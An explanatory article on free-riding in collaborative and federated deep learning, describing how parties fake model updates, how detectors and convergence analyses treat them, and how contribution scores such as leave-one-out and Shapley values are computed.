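# Detecting free-riders in collaborative deep learning with contribution-based reputation

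## Training a model together, and why it invites free-riding

In collaborative deep learning, several parties, such as hospitals, banks or people with phones, train a neural network together without pooling their data. Each party trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Because the others can't see those records, they can't easily tell whether they exist. A free-rider tries to get the jointly trained model without contributing real data or training, for example by sending in noise. Contribution-based reputation is one defence. The other parties, or a server acting for them, estimate how much each party's changes help, keep a running score, and reduce what low scorers receive.

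### A round of training with a server

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a program runs labelled examples through it and measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss). The program then computes a gradient to find which direction to shift the parameters to lower the loss, and shifts them slightly that way. Normally all the examples are stored in one data centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the examples on users' phones and called this federated learning.

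A round begins when the server picks the parties that will take part and sends them the current model. Each party trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters. It sends back the difference, which is its update. (The early papers on free-riding call updates "gradients". Some systems send the whole changed model, which comes to the same thing, since the server knows the starting point.) The server then averages what the parties sent, with weights in proportion to their numbers of records, and the average becomes the model for the next round. Write nₖ for the number of records at party k, n for the total, and wₖ for party k's parameters after local training. The rule is:

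new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. A hospital with 900 records trains the model and returns 0.60, and a clinic with 100 records returns 0.40. The server weights each value by that party's share of the records, so the new value is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58. It does this for every parameter, then starts another round. One of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan's team used had 1,663,370 parameters. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 500 to 10,000 as the typical number of rounds for training across phones. The server never sees the records, so the weights 0.9 and 0.1 depend on the record counts that the parties report.

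Averaging the parameters of separately trained models doesn't always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images each. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why participants all start each round from the same model. Free-riders also want this improvement over training alone.

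### The same round between peers

Decentralised learning uses no server. Avent and colleagues describe it as a graph in which the points are parties and lines connect those that can exchange messages. In each round, a party trains on its own data, swaps parameters with its neighbours and averages its own with theirs.

Suppose three parties form a chain, A–B–C, and after local training they hold 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for some parameter. A averages with B and gets 0.65. B averages with both neighbours and stays at 0.5, and C averages with B and gets 0.35. The gap between A and C has halved, from 0.6 to 0.3, and would halve again with each further exchange if nobody trained in between. Each party keeps its own local copy of the model, and averaging brings these copies closer together without creating a global model.

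If the server fails, everything stops, and if an intruder takes it over, the whole network is at risk. Rivals also may not agree on whom to trust with it. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites both problems as reasons for building FDPDDL (Fair and Differentially Private Decentralised Deep Learning), one of the founding reputation schemes. Even without a server, someone still needs the authority to choose the model and sort out errors.

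These designs borrow two tools. The first is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from the input of a randomised computation can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Parties usually achieve it by adding random noise to what they release. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

A shared ledger, or blockchain, is a record of transactions that its members maintain jointly and can add to but not rewrite. Only approved members can take part in a permissioned ledger, while anyone can join a permissionless one such as Bitcoin's.

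### Even data, uneven data and the validation set

How easily the parties can judge one another depends on their data. When the data are even (IID, in the papers), each party's records look like a random draw from the common pool. Real data are mostly uneven, and Avent's survey lists several ways this happens. Labels can differ by place, since kangaroos are found only in Australia or in zoos. Items with the same label can look different, as a parked car does under snow. Two parties can attach different labels to the same input, and one party can hold far more records than another.

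Uneven data makes junk updates harder to spot, because the only hospital that treats a rare disease will also send updates unlike anyone else's. One way to tell them apart is to compare the model's accuracy with and without the update on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the rater keeps out of training. In FDPDDL, each party reserves 20% of its own data for this. The test is still biased, because a party's validation set resembles the rest of its data. An update that mainly helps the model recognize a disease the party never sees will look worthless to that party.

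### One model for everyone

A party's standalone model is the one it would get by training alone on its own data, and it gives a baseline for what the party gains by joining. Lyu and colleagues use three parties to show the problem with the usual reward. A's own model is 90% accurate, B's is 80% accurate, and C has no data and no model. Whenever C's turn comes, it uploads random or carefully crafted values that don't disturb the training. At the end, all three parties hold the same model.

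The example gives no accuracy for the final model, but if it is 92%, A gains the least, 2 points, despite supplying the best data. B gains 12 points, and C goes from nothing to 92%. C's reward would also have been the same whatever it had sent.

A party that does have data gains from training honestly only if the improvement its data bring to the shared model is worth more to it than the computing, the privacy risk and the help to competitors. That improvement may be large in a group of two, but in a group of a hundred it will often be tiny, and the shared model will be good without that party's data.

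A has no reason to free-ride here, because without its data the joint model would be roughly B's, at 80%, and A already has a better one. But A can decline to join, and then B loses as well. In small groups this is probably the worse damage, because the party that can contribute the most also gains the least from joining, and the presence of a party like C may be enough to deter it.

C's direct effect on training can be slight. Say A's update moves a parameter by +0.3 and B's moves it by +0.1. With equal weights the average step is +0.2, and if C joins and returns the model unchanged, the step shrinks to about +0.13. Training slows but moves in the same direction. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) gave formal guarantees that free-riders of this kind still end up with the model that the honest parties are building. In *Incentive-Based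 Federated Learning*, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) agree that training mostly converges with free-riders present, but hold that the shared model gets worse. The harm probably depends largely on what the free-rider sends, since a copy of the old model slows training and random noise can reduce accuracy. In either case there is no obvious failure, so the honest parties may never notice.

### Who takes part, and who worries

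Competitors have the most reason to object to free-riding. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes several banks that want a joint model of the creditworthiness of small and medium businesses. The larger banks hold more of the data, but they are reluctant to train on their best records because smaller banks that receive the same model may use it to take market share. Hospitals with carefully labelled scans can be similarly reluctant to train with partners who bring poor ones. Fraboni's team consider free-riding most serious where data are scarce and the model has high commercial value, which is also where a joint model is most useful.

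The kind of party matters as much as the motive, and Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. When organisations train together, there are typically 2 to 100 of them. Each has a name, may take part in every round, and may carry information from one round to the next. When devices train together, there may be up to ten billion. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, has no identifiers for addressing individual devices, and will probably never select the same device twice in one task.

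A reputation has to belong to an identifiable participant, so it suits organisations much better than anonymous devices, for which the server would have to judge each update on its own. The paper with the bank example also assumes organisations, such as financial or biomedical institutions with legal duties. Its scheme, FPPDL (Fair and Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning), works without a server.

Real organisations have used very little of this so far. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on training across organisations. All of them described projects that rely on legal contracts, and every deployed system had a single trusted coordinator. The interviewers found one real-world use of contribution estimates, by academic researchers whose system was outside the clients' network.

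The same interviews suggest that free-riding is a problem in practice as well as in papers. Clients worried about getting a fair share of the benefit, while those with the least or the poorest data often stood to gain the most. As a result, collaborations tend to form only among organisations of similar size. Contracts work for these partnerships, but the unequal ones, where a contribution score would matter most, mostly never start. This is only an interpretation, based on 21 interviews. At least one person at a client organisation also expected collaborations to stop relying on a central coordinator: "Eventually, I don't think people would like to trust a single party."

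### What a scheme has to settle

Anyone who wants more than a contract has to determine what each party contributed, who keeps the score, and what happens to a party with a low score. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya divide the work similarly, with one layer of the system that evaluates contributions, one that tracks trust and reputation over time, and two that calculate and pay rewards.

The same update can help one party and do nothing for another, so its value depends on which party receives it. If a server scores the contributions, every party has to trust the server. If the parties keep the scores themselves, they can disagree or lie. A penalty harsh enough to deter free-riders may also punish an honest party that has little data or unusual data.

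File-sharing networks had a free-riding problem long before machine learning did. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) studied a network whose users downloaded files directly from one another's computers. It sampled traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. The users who did share did not necessarily have files that others wanted, which suggests that volume is a poor measure of contribution. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures and reported that the network was increasingly in decline. It explained that uploading brings the uploader some inconvenience and no benefit, so users rationally choose not to share, and the whole system suffers.

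In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina had already proposed a way to keep score without a central authority, aimed at users who spread fake files. Each user counts good downloads minus bad ones from every other user, sets negative totals to zero and divides each total by their sum. Suppose a user has had 8 good and 2 bad files from X, 3 good and 1 bad from Y, and 5 bad ones from Z. The totals are 6, 2 and −5, so the trust scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The network then combines everyone's scores, giving more weight to raters who are well trusted.

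The method has two weaknesses that reappeared in later schemes for neural networks. It gives proven cheats and strangers the same score, zero. To break up groups of colluding users who praise one another, it also relies on a few users whom everyone trusts from the start.

Applying the idea to neural networks took some rethinking, because a user can open a file and see that it is fake, whereas an update is a long list of numbers that can be judged only by its effect on a model. In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, which went online in June 2019, parties rate one another and receive better or worse versions of the model based on those ratings. That November, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) studied free-riding from the attacker's side in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, which they presented as the first work on free-rider attacks in this setting. They reasoned that if taking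 part earns a reward, a party with no data has a motive to make updates up.

FDPDDL and two schemes closer to ordinary federated learning followed in 2020. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* introduced CFFL, which derives reputations from performance on a validation set and again leaves the parties with different models. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* introduced RFFL, in which a server keeps the reputations, hides them from the participants and removes anyone whose reputation falls below a threshold.

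Free-riding among organisations was still an open problem in April 2026. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) addressed free-riders that train honestly in the early rounds and then stop, which an existing detector struggled to catch.

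## What counts as free-riding

A free-rider takes the joint model without contributing real data or training, and hides this from the other parties. Lin and colleagues count a party as a free-rider when it fakes its update and presents it as the result of training on its own data. A clinic that tells its partners it has no records, and gets the model anyway, is not a free-rider in this sense.

Definitions differ on whether a free-rider must lack data. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for parties with no local data. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), applies it to any party that benefits from the final model without contributing to its training, whether for lack of data, privacy concerns or limited computing power. The wider definition works better here because a party that has data but doesn't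 train on it contributes no more than a party with no data.

### Why a party would fake an update

Lyu and colleagues list three motives for free-riding. A party may have no data to train on, it may fear that anything it releases will expose its data, or it may want to save computation, since faking an update can take a single subtraction.

Different motives for free-riding probably need different remedies. A party without data can't produce a real update, whatever the reward. A party worried about privacy may contribute if it can limit what it releases. FPPDL and FDPDDL both allow this by letting each party set a sharing level, the fraction of its samples or update values it will release, though a low level earns fewer credits. A party that only wants to save computing should start training once sending fake updates gets it a clearly worse model.

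Wang, Chang and colleagues divide free-riders into two categories in *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*. An anonymous free-rider has neither data nor the means to train a large model, and may be a fake client created only to obtain the parameters. A selfish free-rider is a real client that has its own data but won't use it. It can be harder to detect because it can do a little real training when that helps most. In the team's attack, the selfish free-rider trains on a public dataset in the first round, so its first update looks credible to the server. In later rounds, it predicts plausible updates using an optimiser, the routine that normally turns gradients into parameter changes.

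They tried this against RFFL, the scheme in which a server keeps the reputations. RFFL had removed every free-rider that only added noise. Under the new attack, it instead removed 61.67% of the honest parties in tests on handwritten digits and 37.78% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Lin's team had expected a party that trained on some other dataset to be easy to catch, because the server could test its update on a validation set. RFFL doesn't use a validation set, so its failure doesn't contradict that expectation.

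### The known disguises

Write w(t) for the global model that the server sends out in round t. An honest party trains it and returns w(t) plus a real update. A free-rider has to put something in the update's place, and all it has to work with is the models it has received so far and the settings of the training. The main forms are these:

| Form | Model the party returns in round t | Weak point |
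|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model ("plain" free-riding) | w(t) | The update is exactly zero |
| Added noise ("disguised" free-riding) | w(t) + φ(t) × ε | The update has no consistent direction |
| Random values | w(t) + r, each entry of r between −R and R | No direction, and R is a guess |
| Replay ("delta weights") | w(t) + [w(t) − w(t−1)] | Two free-riders send identical updates |
| Replay with noise | w(t) + [w(t) − w(t−1)] + φ(t) × ε | The noise needs the right size |

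Here ε is a fresh set of draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and φ(t) sets their size.

A server detects the plain form, in which the free-rider returns the model unchanged, by subtracting the model it sent from the one it received. Adding noise and sending random values are similar, since in both cases the update is a list of random numbers. The free-rider has to choose how large to make those numbers, and Fraboni and colleagues give a method that needs no data. The free-rider measures the spread, σ, of the parameter changes between the first two global models, and in round t adds noise of size σ × t^(−γ), where γ controls how quickly the noise fades. With σ = 0.02 and γ = 1, the noise is 0.02 in the first round and 0.002 in the tenth. The noise shrinks to match honest updates, which also tend to shrink as the model comes to fit the data.

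Random numbers can match the size of an honest update but not its direction. Honest parties with similar data change many of the same parameters in the same direction, while a long list of random numbers matches the direction of their changes for only about half the parameters.

Replaying the last round's average update solves this for the free-rider. Suppose a parameter stood at 0.50 last round and four parties sent changes of +0.07, +0.05, +0.04 and 0, the last from a free-rider with nothing to replay yet. The server added the average, +0.04, and sent out 0.54. The free-rider now subtracts 0.50 from 0.54 and returns +0.04 as its own work. With equal weights, the difference between two successive global models is exactly the average of the updates in between, so the free-rider submits a real product of training that the other parties did one round earlier.

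After the first few rounds, the parameters change only slightly from one round to the next, so last round's average is still close to what an honest party would send now. Lin and colleagues therefore expected a replay to pass most checks that look for a drop in accuracy on a validation set, and it might even raise the accuracy.

Replays can also differ from honest updates in size and spread. If the server applies only 0.3 of the average in each round, the difference between two models is only 0.3 times the size of an average update. If the server calls on a party in one round out of ten, the difference covers ten rounds and is too large, although the free-rider can roughly correct it by dividing by ten. Averaging also reduces the spread of the values. When Lin's team gave most parties images of a single digit, each honest update changed a limited set of parameters a lot, and the values in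 the replay had a visibly smaller spread. Adding noise can correct this, and it also keeps two free-riders from sending the same numbers.

Nakamura has since described another version, designed to fool detectors that require traces of the training itself. It divides the replay into equal slices, one for each training step an honest party would take, and adds noise to each slice.

### The first detector

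Lin and colleagues treated free-riders as statistical outliers. They divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 100 parties and made one of them a free-rider that sent random values. Their first detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. The free-rider's update had the smallest reconstruction error, although unusual inputs should have large ones. Its values all lay between −0.0001 and 0.0001, a much narrower range than those of the honest updates, and the team suspected that the narrow range made the update easy to memorise.

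A more elaborate detector, DAGMM, also measures the angle between an input and its reconstruction, then estimates how typical the result is. It caught the random values even when the free-rider had chosen a realistic range, but early in training it missed a replay when the server applied only 0.3 of the average. The team then extended it to use the standard deviation of the values in each update. The extended version, STD-DAGMM, picked out a lone free-rider in each attack they tried, including replay with noise.

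With 20 free-riders among the 100 parties, all replaying with noise, no threshold separated them completely from the honest parties. The tests used only MNIST and one small network, and assumed that free-riders cheat in every round and never collude. Chen and colleagues add that the detector needs enough honest parties to train it beforehand. Historically, the work matters mostly for its list of attacks, which Nakamura still uses as a test in 2026.

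### Why the model still converges

Fraboni and colleagues studied what fake updates do to the shared model. Let m be the share of all records that the free-riders declare as theirs, and let h(w) be the model that the honest parties would produce together if they started from w. When the free-riders return the model unchanged, the server computes:

new w = (1 − m) × h(w) + m × w

Once honest training has converged, h(w) equals w and the formula gives w again, so free-riders don't change the model that training converges to. But they slow training. Suppose the honest parties alone would halve the remaining distance to that model in every round, and so cover 99% of it in about 7 rounds. If free-riders declare half the records, each round removes only a quarter of the remaining distance, and covering 99% takes about 16 rounds. If they declare 90%, each round removes a twentieth, and it takes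 about 90 rounds.

The theorem concerns the average over many runs. Individual runs vary around the honest result, and they vary more when the free-riders declare a larger share of the records. Noise adds to this variation, but if the noise fades over the rounds, as the random fluctuations of honest training may also do, the added variation fades too. The proof assumes that each party's loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, which is a considerable simplification for a neural network.

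The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Five honest parties trained with up to 45 free-riders. When the task was predicting the next character in Shakespeare, the final accuracy stayed within the range seen in 30 runs with only honest parties. Training was slightly slower when free-riders declared half of the records. When they declared 90%, the loss did not reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds, and the accuracy looked normal only because it levels off early on this task. Nakamura assumes that free-riders are always a minority, since a model that never improves is no use to them, but according to Fraboni's results, a group that is half free-riders can still get a good model.

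The theorems cover free-riders that return the model unchanged or add noise to it, but not those that replay an earlier update. Replaying probably slows training even less. When honest updates stay steady from round to round, a replaying party sends what the average party would have sent, so it doesn't shrink the averaged update.

Convergence results always compare the trained model with the one the honest parties would have built alone. This comparison is appropriate for free-riders who have no data. But when a hospital has 10,000 scans and sends noise instead, the other parties also lose whatever those scans would have added, and no convergence result includes that loss.

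A free-rider can also misstate how many records it holds. If it wants a good model, it should declare few, because that barely disturbs the training, but if rewards depend on the count, it should declare many. Nakamura gives every party equal weight because a server can hardly verify these counts.

### Free-riders who begin honestly

Early work assumed that a free-rider cheats from start to finish. This fits a party without data, which can't train in any round. Nakamura calls these free-riders static, and contrasts them with dynamic ones, who train at first and later stop, perhaps intermittently. A company may stop because its computing budget shrinks, its privacy worries grow, or a partner becomes a rival. It may also have planned the switch to avoid suspicion.

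Nakamura equates static free-riders with anonymous ones and dynamic free-riders with selfish ones. The categories overlap but aren't the same, because a party with plenty of data can also do nothing from the first round.

Dynamic free-riding works well against any detector that accumulates evidence over many rounds. In Nakamura's tests, 30% of the parties trained honestly for two rounds and then free-rode from the third. An older detector from Chen's team adds up traces of training over all rounds, so the honest rounds still counted in the free-riders' favour after they stopped training. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.198 against replays on evenly divided MNIST data. Against random values on a census dataset it was 0.976, so the weakness depends heavily on the data and on what the free-riders submit. A reputation built up over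 many rounds can be exploited in the same way.

Dynamic free-riding also changes what the word describes. It fits what a party does in a given round better than it fits the party.

### The party with ten records

An honest party with very little data can look much like a free-rider. For example, a clinic might declare ten labelled scans, have exactly ten, and train on them as agreed, yet its update may be too erratic to help anyone. The clinic is a weak contributor, not a free-rider, because its data and training are real and it has claimed nothing false.

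Now suppose the clinic copies each scan 60 times and reports having 600. If four other parties hold 600 scans each, its weight in the average rises from about 0.4% to 20%. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a party that duplicates a very small amount of data until it matches the average size, and classes it as a "non-adversarial" free-rider. A measure based only on the amount of data would miss this party. The paper's method uses the updates instead. It identified the party reliably from the middle of training, but made more mistakes early on.

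The clinic's offence is passing off copies as separate patients. Copying alone is not an offence, since in FDPDDL every party that holds text records repeats each one 100 times to help train a generator of artificial samples. The clinic has also contributed ten real scans and some real training, so "free-rider" barely fits and "fraud" might be more accurate.

Some cheating takes so much work that it stops being free-riding. Lyu and colleagues mention a party with no data that labels by hand the artificial samples it receives from others, then trains on them. They consider this far too much work for complex tasks, but a party that did it would have produced labelled data, which is what the others wanted from it.

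### The hospital with the rare disease

If only one hospital treats a rare disease, raters who never see that disease may judge its contribution worthless, even if it has thousands of good records and trains on all of them.

*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* recommends that the other parties avoid one whose data differ from everyone else's, and calls it reasonable to lower that party's credibility. Learning from it is unlikely to improve their models on their own data, so the advice is sound as long as they never encounter cases like that party's. But a hospital that joined in order to recognise kinds of patients it hasn't yet seen would lose its most valuable partner by following the advice.

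Recent work requires a detector to protect such parties. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) calls them Mavericks and includes a test with a free-rider and a Maverick in the same group. It converts each party's contribution into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and flags parties below a threshold. This can separate the two only if the Maverick's estimated contribution is higher than the free-rider's. If eight ordinary parties score 0.5 while the free-rider and the Maverick both score 0.1, any threshold that catches one also catches the other. The paper reports that its estimate keeps informative and uninformative parties well separated even in the mixed group.

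### Duplicates and saboteurs

Two honest parties can also look useless if their data overlap. If two hospitals hold nearly the same records, neither gains much from the other's updates. The FPPDL paper advises them not to download from each other, and advises the other parties to download from only one of them. If a rater tests each hospital by leaving it out, the result hardly changes, because the other hospital supplies the same information. Both then score near zero, although removing both could make the model significantly worse. A replay is similarly redundant, since it repeats last round's average.

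A saboteur, or poisoner, tries to make the shared model worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. It may have excellent data and train very hard. According to Chen and colleagues, a free-rider wants the model and means no harm, so it prefers fake updates that have little effect. Defences against sabotage tend to miss free-riders because they look for abnormal updates, and Fraboni's team point out that a free-rider's update is designed to be ordinary.

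Still, a free-rider and a saboteur can send the same message. A free-rider who sets the range of its random values too wide will damage the model by accident. A saboteur can behave well while others are rating it and then send random updates, a weakness that the FPPDL paper acknowledges.

### What a score says about intent

The founding schemes did not apply these distinctions consistently. The FPPDL paper states that low-contribution parties "are not malicious" and that they follow the protocol honestly but contribute little, nothing or something harmful. It later classes the free-rider without data as a low-contribution party, although a free-rider that returns random labels is plainly breaking the protocol. A few sentences after that, it calls the same party malicious. The scheme's main assumption is that parties may be curious about each other's data but operate honestly. Hewa Kaluannakkage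 and Buyya consider such obedience to the protocol unrealistic in real distributed systems.

FDPDDL is more consistent. Lyu and colleagues call free-riders malicious and place them in a larger group of "non-credible" parties. The researchers also include honest parties whose data is limited or very different from the majority's, and consider it reasonable to give these parties low credibility or even isolate them.

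In the opening stage of both schemes, however, every party takes the same test. Each party labels artificial samples made by the others, and falls below the threshold if its labels too rarely match the majority's. A party can fail because it guesses or because its patients differ from the others'.

A usefulness score measures an update's effect on a model. A replayed update may score well even though its sender did no training, while a clinic with only ten scans may score badly despite doing everything it promised. A hospital whose training program crashes and returns the old model sends exactly what a plain free-rider sends.

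The score also depends on what the rater measures. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, estimated how much each party contributed to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and its fairness between groups. No party contributed most to every quality, and the qualities were largely independent, so a party that adds nothing to accuracy may still make the model more robust.

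Why an update was useless matters less for setting rewards, because a scheme can base them on usefulness alone. But accusing a party of free-riding requires evidence of what it did, such as traces of its training or an audit of its records. Isolation falls between the two. FDPDDL isolates parties based only on their scores, so the hospital with the rare disease can lose access to the others' updates just as a free-rider would.

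## How a party's contribution is measured

Measuring a contribution usually involves two choices. One is how to value a model, for example by its accuracy on a validation set. The other is how to divide the credit for that model among the parties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, treat these as separate problems and compare the main solutions to each. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who built the 2022 free-rider detector.)

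Each party's true contribution to a neural network is unknown, so the scores were tested indirectly. Eight parties were scored and then removed one at a time, starting with the highest score, and after each removal the remaining parties trained a model whose accuracy was measured. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly.

In the table, v(S) is the value of the model that a group S produces, N is the group of all n parties, uᵢ is party i's update, and u is the combined update.

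| Measure | Score of party i | What the evaluator must hold | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared size | i's records ÷ all records | The parties' own counts | Almost none | False counts, copies, wrong labels |
| Validation accuracy | v({i}) | A validation set and each update | n tests | Data that help only in combination |
| Leave-one-out | v(N) − v(N without i) | The same | n + 1 tests | Parties with overlapping data |
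| Shapley value | Average gain when i joins, over all orders of joining | The same | Up to 2ⁿ tests | Whether real training produced the gain |
| Similarity | cos(uᵢ, u) | The updates | n comparisons | Useful but unusual data |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | The last layer of each update | n small matrix calculations | Amount of data, overlap |

### Counting records

The measure that takes the least computation is the number of records each party reports, which federated averaging already uses to weight the updates. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it ranked parties about as well as accuracy did when their records differed only in number, but less well when the mix of labels differed too. It also doesn't reflect wrong labels or invented records, and a party can raise its score by duplicating its records.

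Another option is to measure how widely the records spread out. If X is a table with a row for each record and a column for each feature, its "volume" is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX. Copying records inflates the volume even more than it inflates a count of records. With 16 features, including every record twice multiplies the volume by 2⁸, or 256.

A corrected version, RobustVolume, divides the range of the features into small cubes and replaces the records in each cube with a single representative. It then multiplies the volume of these representatives by 1 + α + α² + … for each cube, with one more power of α for every record. If α is 0.01, a cube with one record contributes a factor of 1.01 and a cube with 60 copies contributes about 1.0101, so copying records barely increases the volume. But the formula ignores labels, so a hospital gets the same volume whether its diagnoses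 are correct or random. The evaluator also has to either see the records, which federated learning is meant to avoid, or trust the party's own calculation.

### Testing each update alone

An evaluator with a validation set can score each party by testing its model, as CFFL does. Chen's team tested a version in which each party trains alone. This version nearly matched the best method when the parties differed only in how much data they had, but fell behind when their mixes of labels differed.

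Scoring each party by its local model's accuracy on a validation set can favour a party that does nothing. Suppose the global model is 85% accurate. A free-rider that returns it unchanged scores 85, while a clinic that trains honestly on lopsided data scores 80, even though averaging its update with the others' would improve the global model. Subtracting the global model's 85 from each score gives the free-rider 0 and the clinic −5. To give the clinic credit, the evaluator has to test its update together with other parties' updates.

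A party's measured contribution also depends on the choice of metric. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is 99% accurate. Its F1 score averaged over the two classes, the metric Chen's team recommend for very unbalanced data, is only about 0.5. Someone also has to supply the validation set, and Pan, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* that it is hard to find one that all parties can access and agree on.

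### Leaving one party out

Leave-one-out compares the model that everyone produces with the model that everyone except party i produces:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

To measure the contributions of n parties by leaving out one at a time, the evaluator needs n + 1 models, one for the full group and one for each group with a party missing. FDPDDL uses a form of this leave-one-out method when parties rate one another.

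Suppose A and B hold identical data and C holds none. Any group that includes A or B is worth, say, 30 points of accuracy above guessing, and any other group is worth 0. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0, because the group without A still has B and is still worth 30. B scores 0 for the same reason, and C scores 0 because it adds nothing. The two honest parties get the same score as the free-rider, and a scheme that expelled every party with a zero would lose all 30 points.

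Real parties often hold similar records, though rarely identical ones. When the eight parties had the same mix of labels, leave-one-out was only slightly better than removing parties at random. It did moderately well when the mixes differed, because each party was harder to replace. Larger groups also make contributions harder to measure. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) used only five parties, partly because most contribution scores approach zero as the group grows.

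An honest party can get a negative score. Pan and colleagues trained honest parties on protein structures represented as graphs, or networks of points and links. Two parties made the shared model worse. Another made it worse at first but contributed the most after many rounds. A free-rider with a steady score of zero would have outranked that party early on, and a scheme that quickly expelled low scorers might have removed the best contributor.

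### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and record how much each adds to the group already there. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(the parties before i, plus i) − v(the parties before i)]

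Three parties can join in six orders. In the example with two duplicates, the first of A and B to arrive always adds 30:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** | **0** |

The Shapley value therefore separates the duplicates from the free-rider. It is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the value of the whole group. Parties that add the same amount to every group get the same score. A party that never adds anything gets zero. If v is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy and robustness, each party's score is the sum of its scores on the two measures. Exact Shapley values also gave the best rankings overall in the test by Chen's team.

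These guarantees concern only what a party's update adds to v. Suppose C replays last round's average update, which is worth 20 on its own. C now adds 20 in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is 40/6, or about 6.7. A and B get about 11.7 each. C receives 22% of the credit without training on anything, because the rule gives credit for the value its update has when no other update is present.

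False identities can also change the split. If A joins under two names with the same data, the group contains three duplicates and each gets 10, so A collects 20 and B drops from 15 to 10. Copying records within a single account doesn't have this effect. When one party in the tests by Chen's team duplicated part of its data, its Shapley value hardly changed on average, while leave-one-out scores varied widely and often rose.

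### Why exact values cost so much

The evaluator must know the value of every possible group, because the values of {A, B} and {A, C} don't determine the value of {A, B, C}. With n parties there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so ten parties form 1,024 groups and twenty form 1,048,576. If each group's model took an hour to train, computing the exact values would take about 43 days for ten parties and 120 years for twenty.

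One shortcut is to reuse the updates from a single training run. After each round, the server has an update from every party, so it can average any subset and test the result without further training. It then adds up each party's scores over the rounds. This replaces 2ⁿ training runs with one, but the server may still have to test 2ⁿ averaged models in every round.

Sampling reduces the number of tests by using a random selection of orders instead of all of them. The evaluator can also stop partway through an order once the group performs almost as well as the full group, since the remaining parties can add little. GTG-Shapley, a widely used approximation, combines reuse, sampling and early stopping, and also skips rounds in which the global model barely improved.

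But sampling can break the rule that equal parties get equal scores. In the example, A's estimate depends on how often it joins before B. With ten random orders, there is about a one in three chance that the split between A and B will be 21 to 9 or more uneven, although their data are identical. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders. The free-rider's estimate is always zero in this example, so only the honest parties' scores are affected by sampling error.

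Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, show the same problem with identical training examples, whose estimated values were unequal. They propose a weaker guarantee, that equal contributors get nearly equal scores with high probability. Their method meets it with less computation by drawing extra samples for whichever estimate is least certain. Pejo points to another source of error, the randomness of training.

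### Comparing the direction of updates

An evaluator with no validation set can compare each update with the combined one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(uᵢ, u) = (uᵢ · u) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖u‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. RFFL calculates reputations from this measure.

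A two-parameter model shows the appeal and the main weakness of scoring each party by the cosine similarity between its update and the average update. Suppose two ordinary hospitals each send the update (3, 0), and a hospital that treats a rare disease sends (0, 3) because its patients require a change to the other parameter. The average is (2, 1), so each ordinary hospital scores 0.89 and the specialist scores 0.45. A free-rider that correctly guesses the average and sends (2, 1) scores 1, the maximum.

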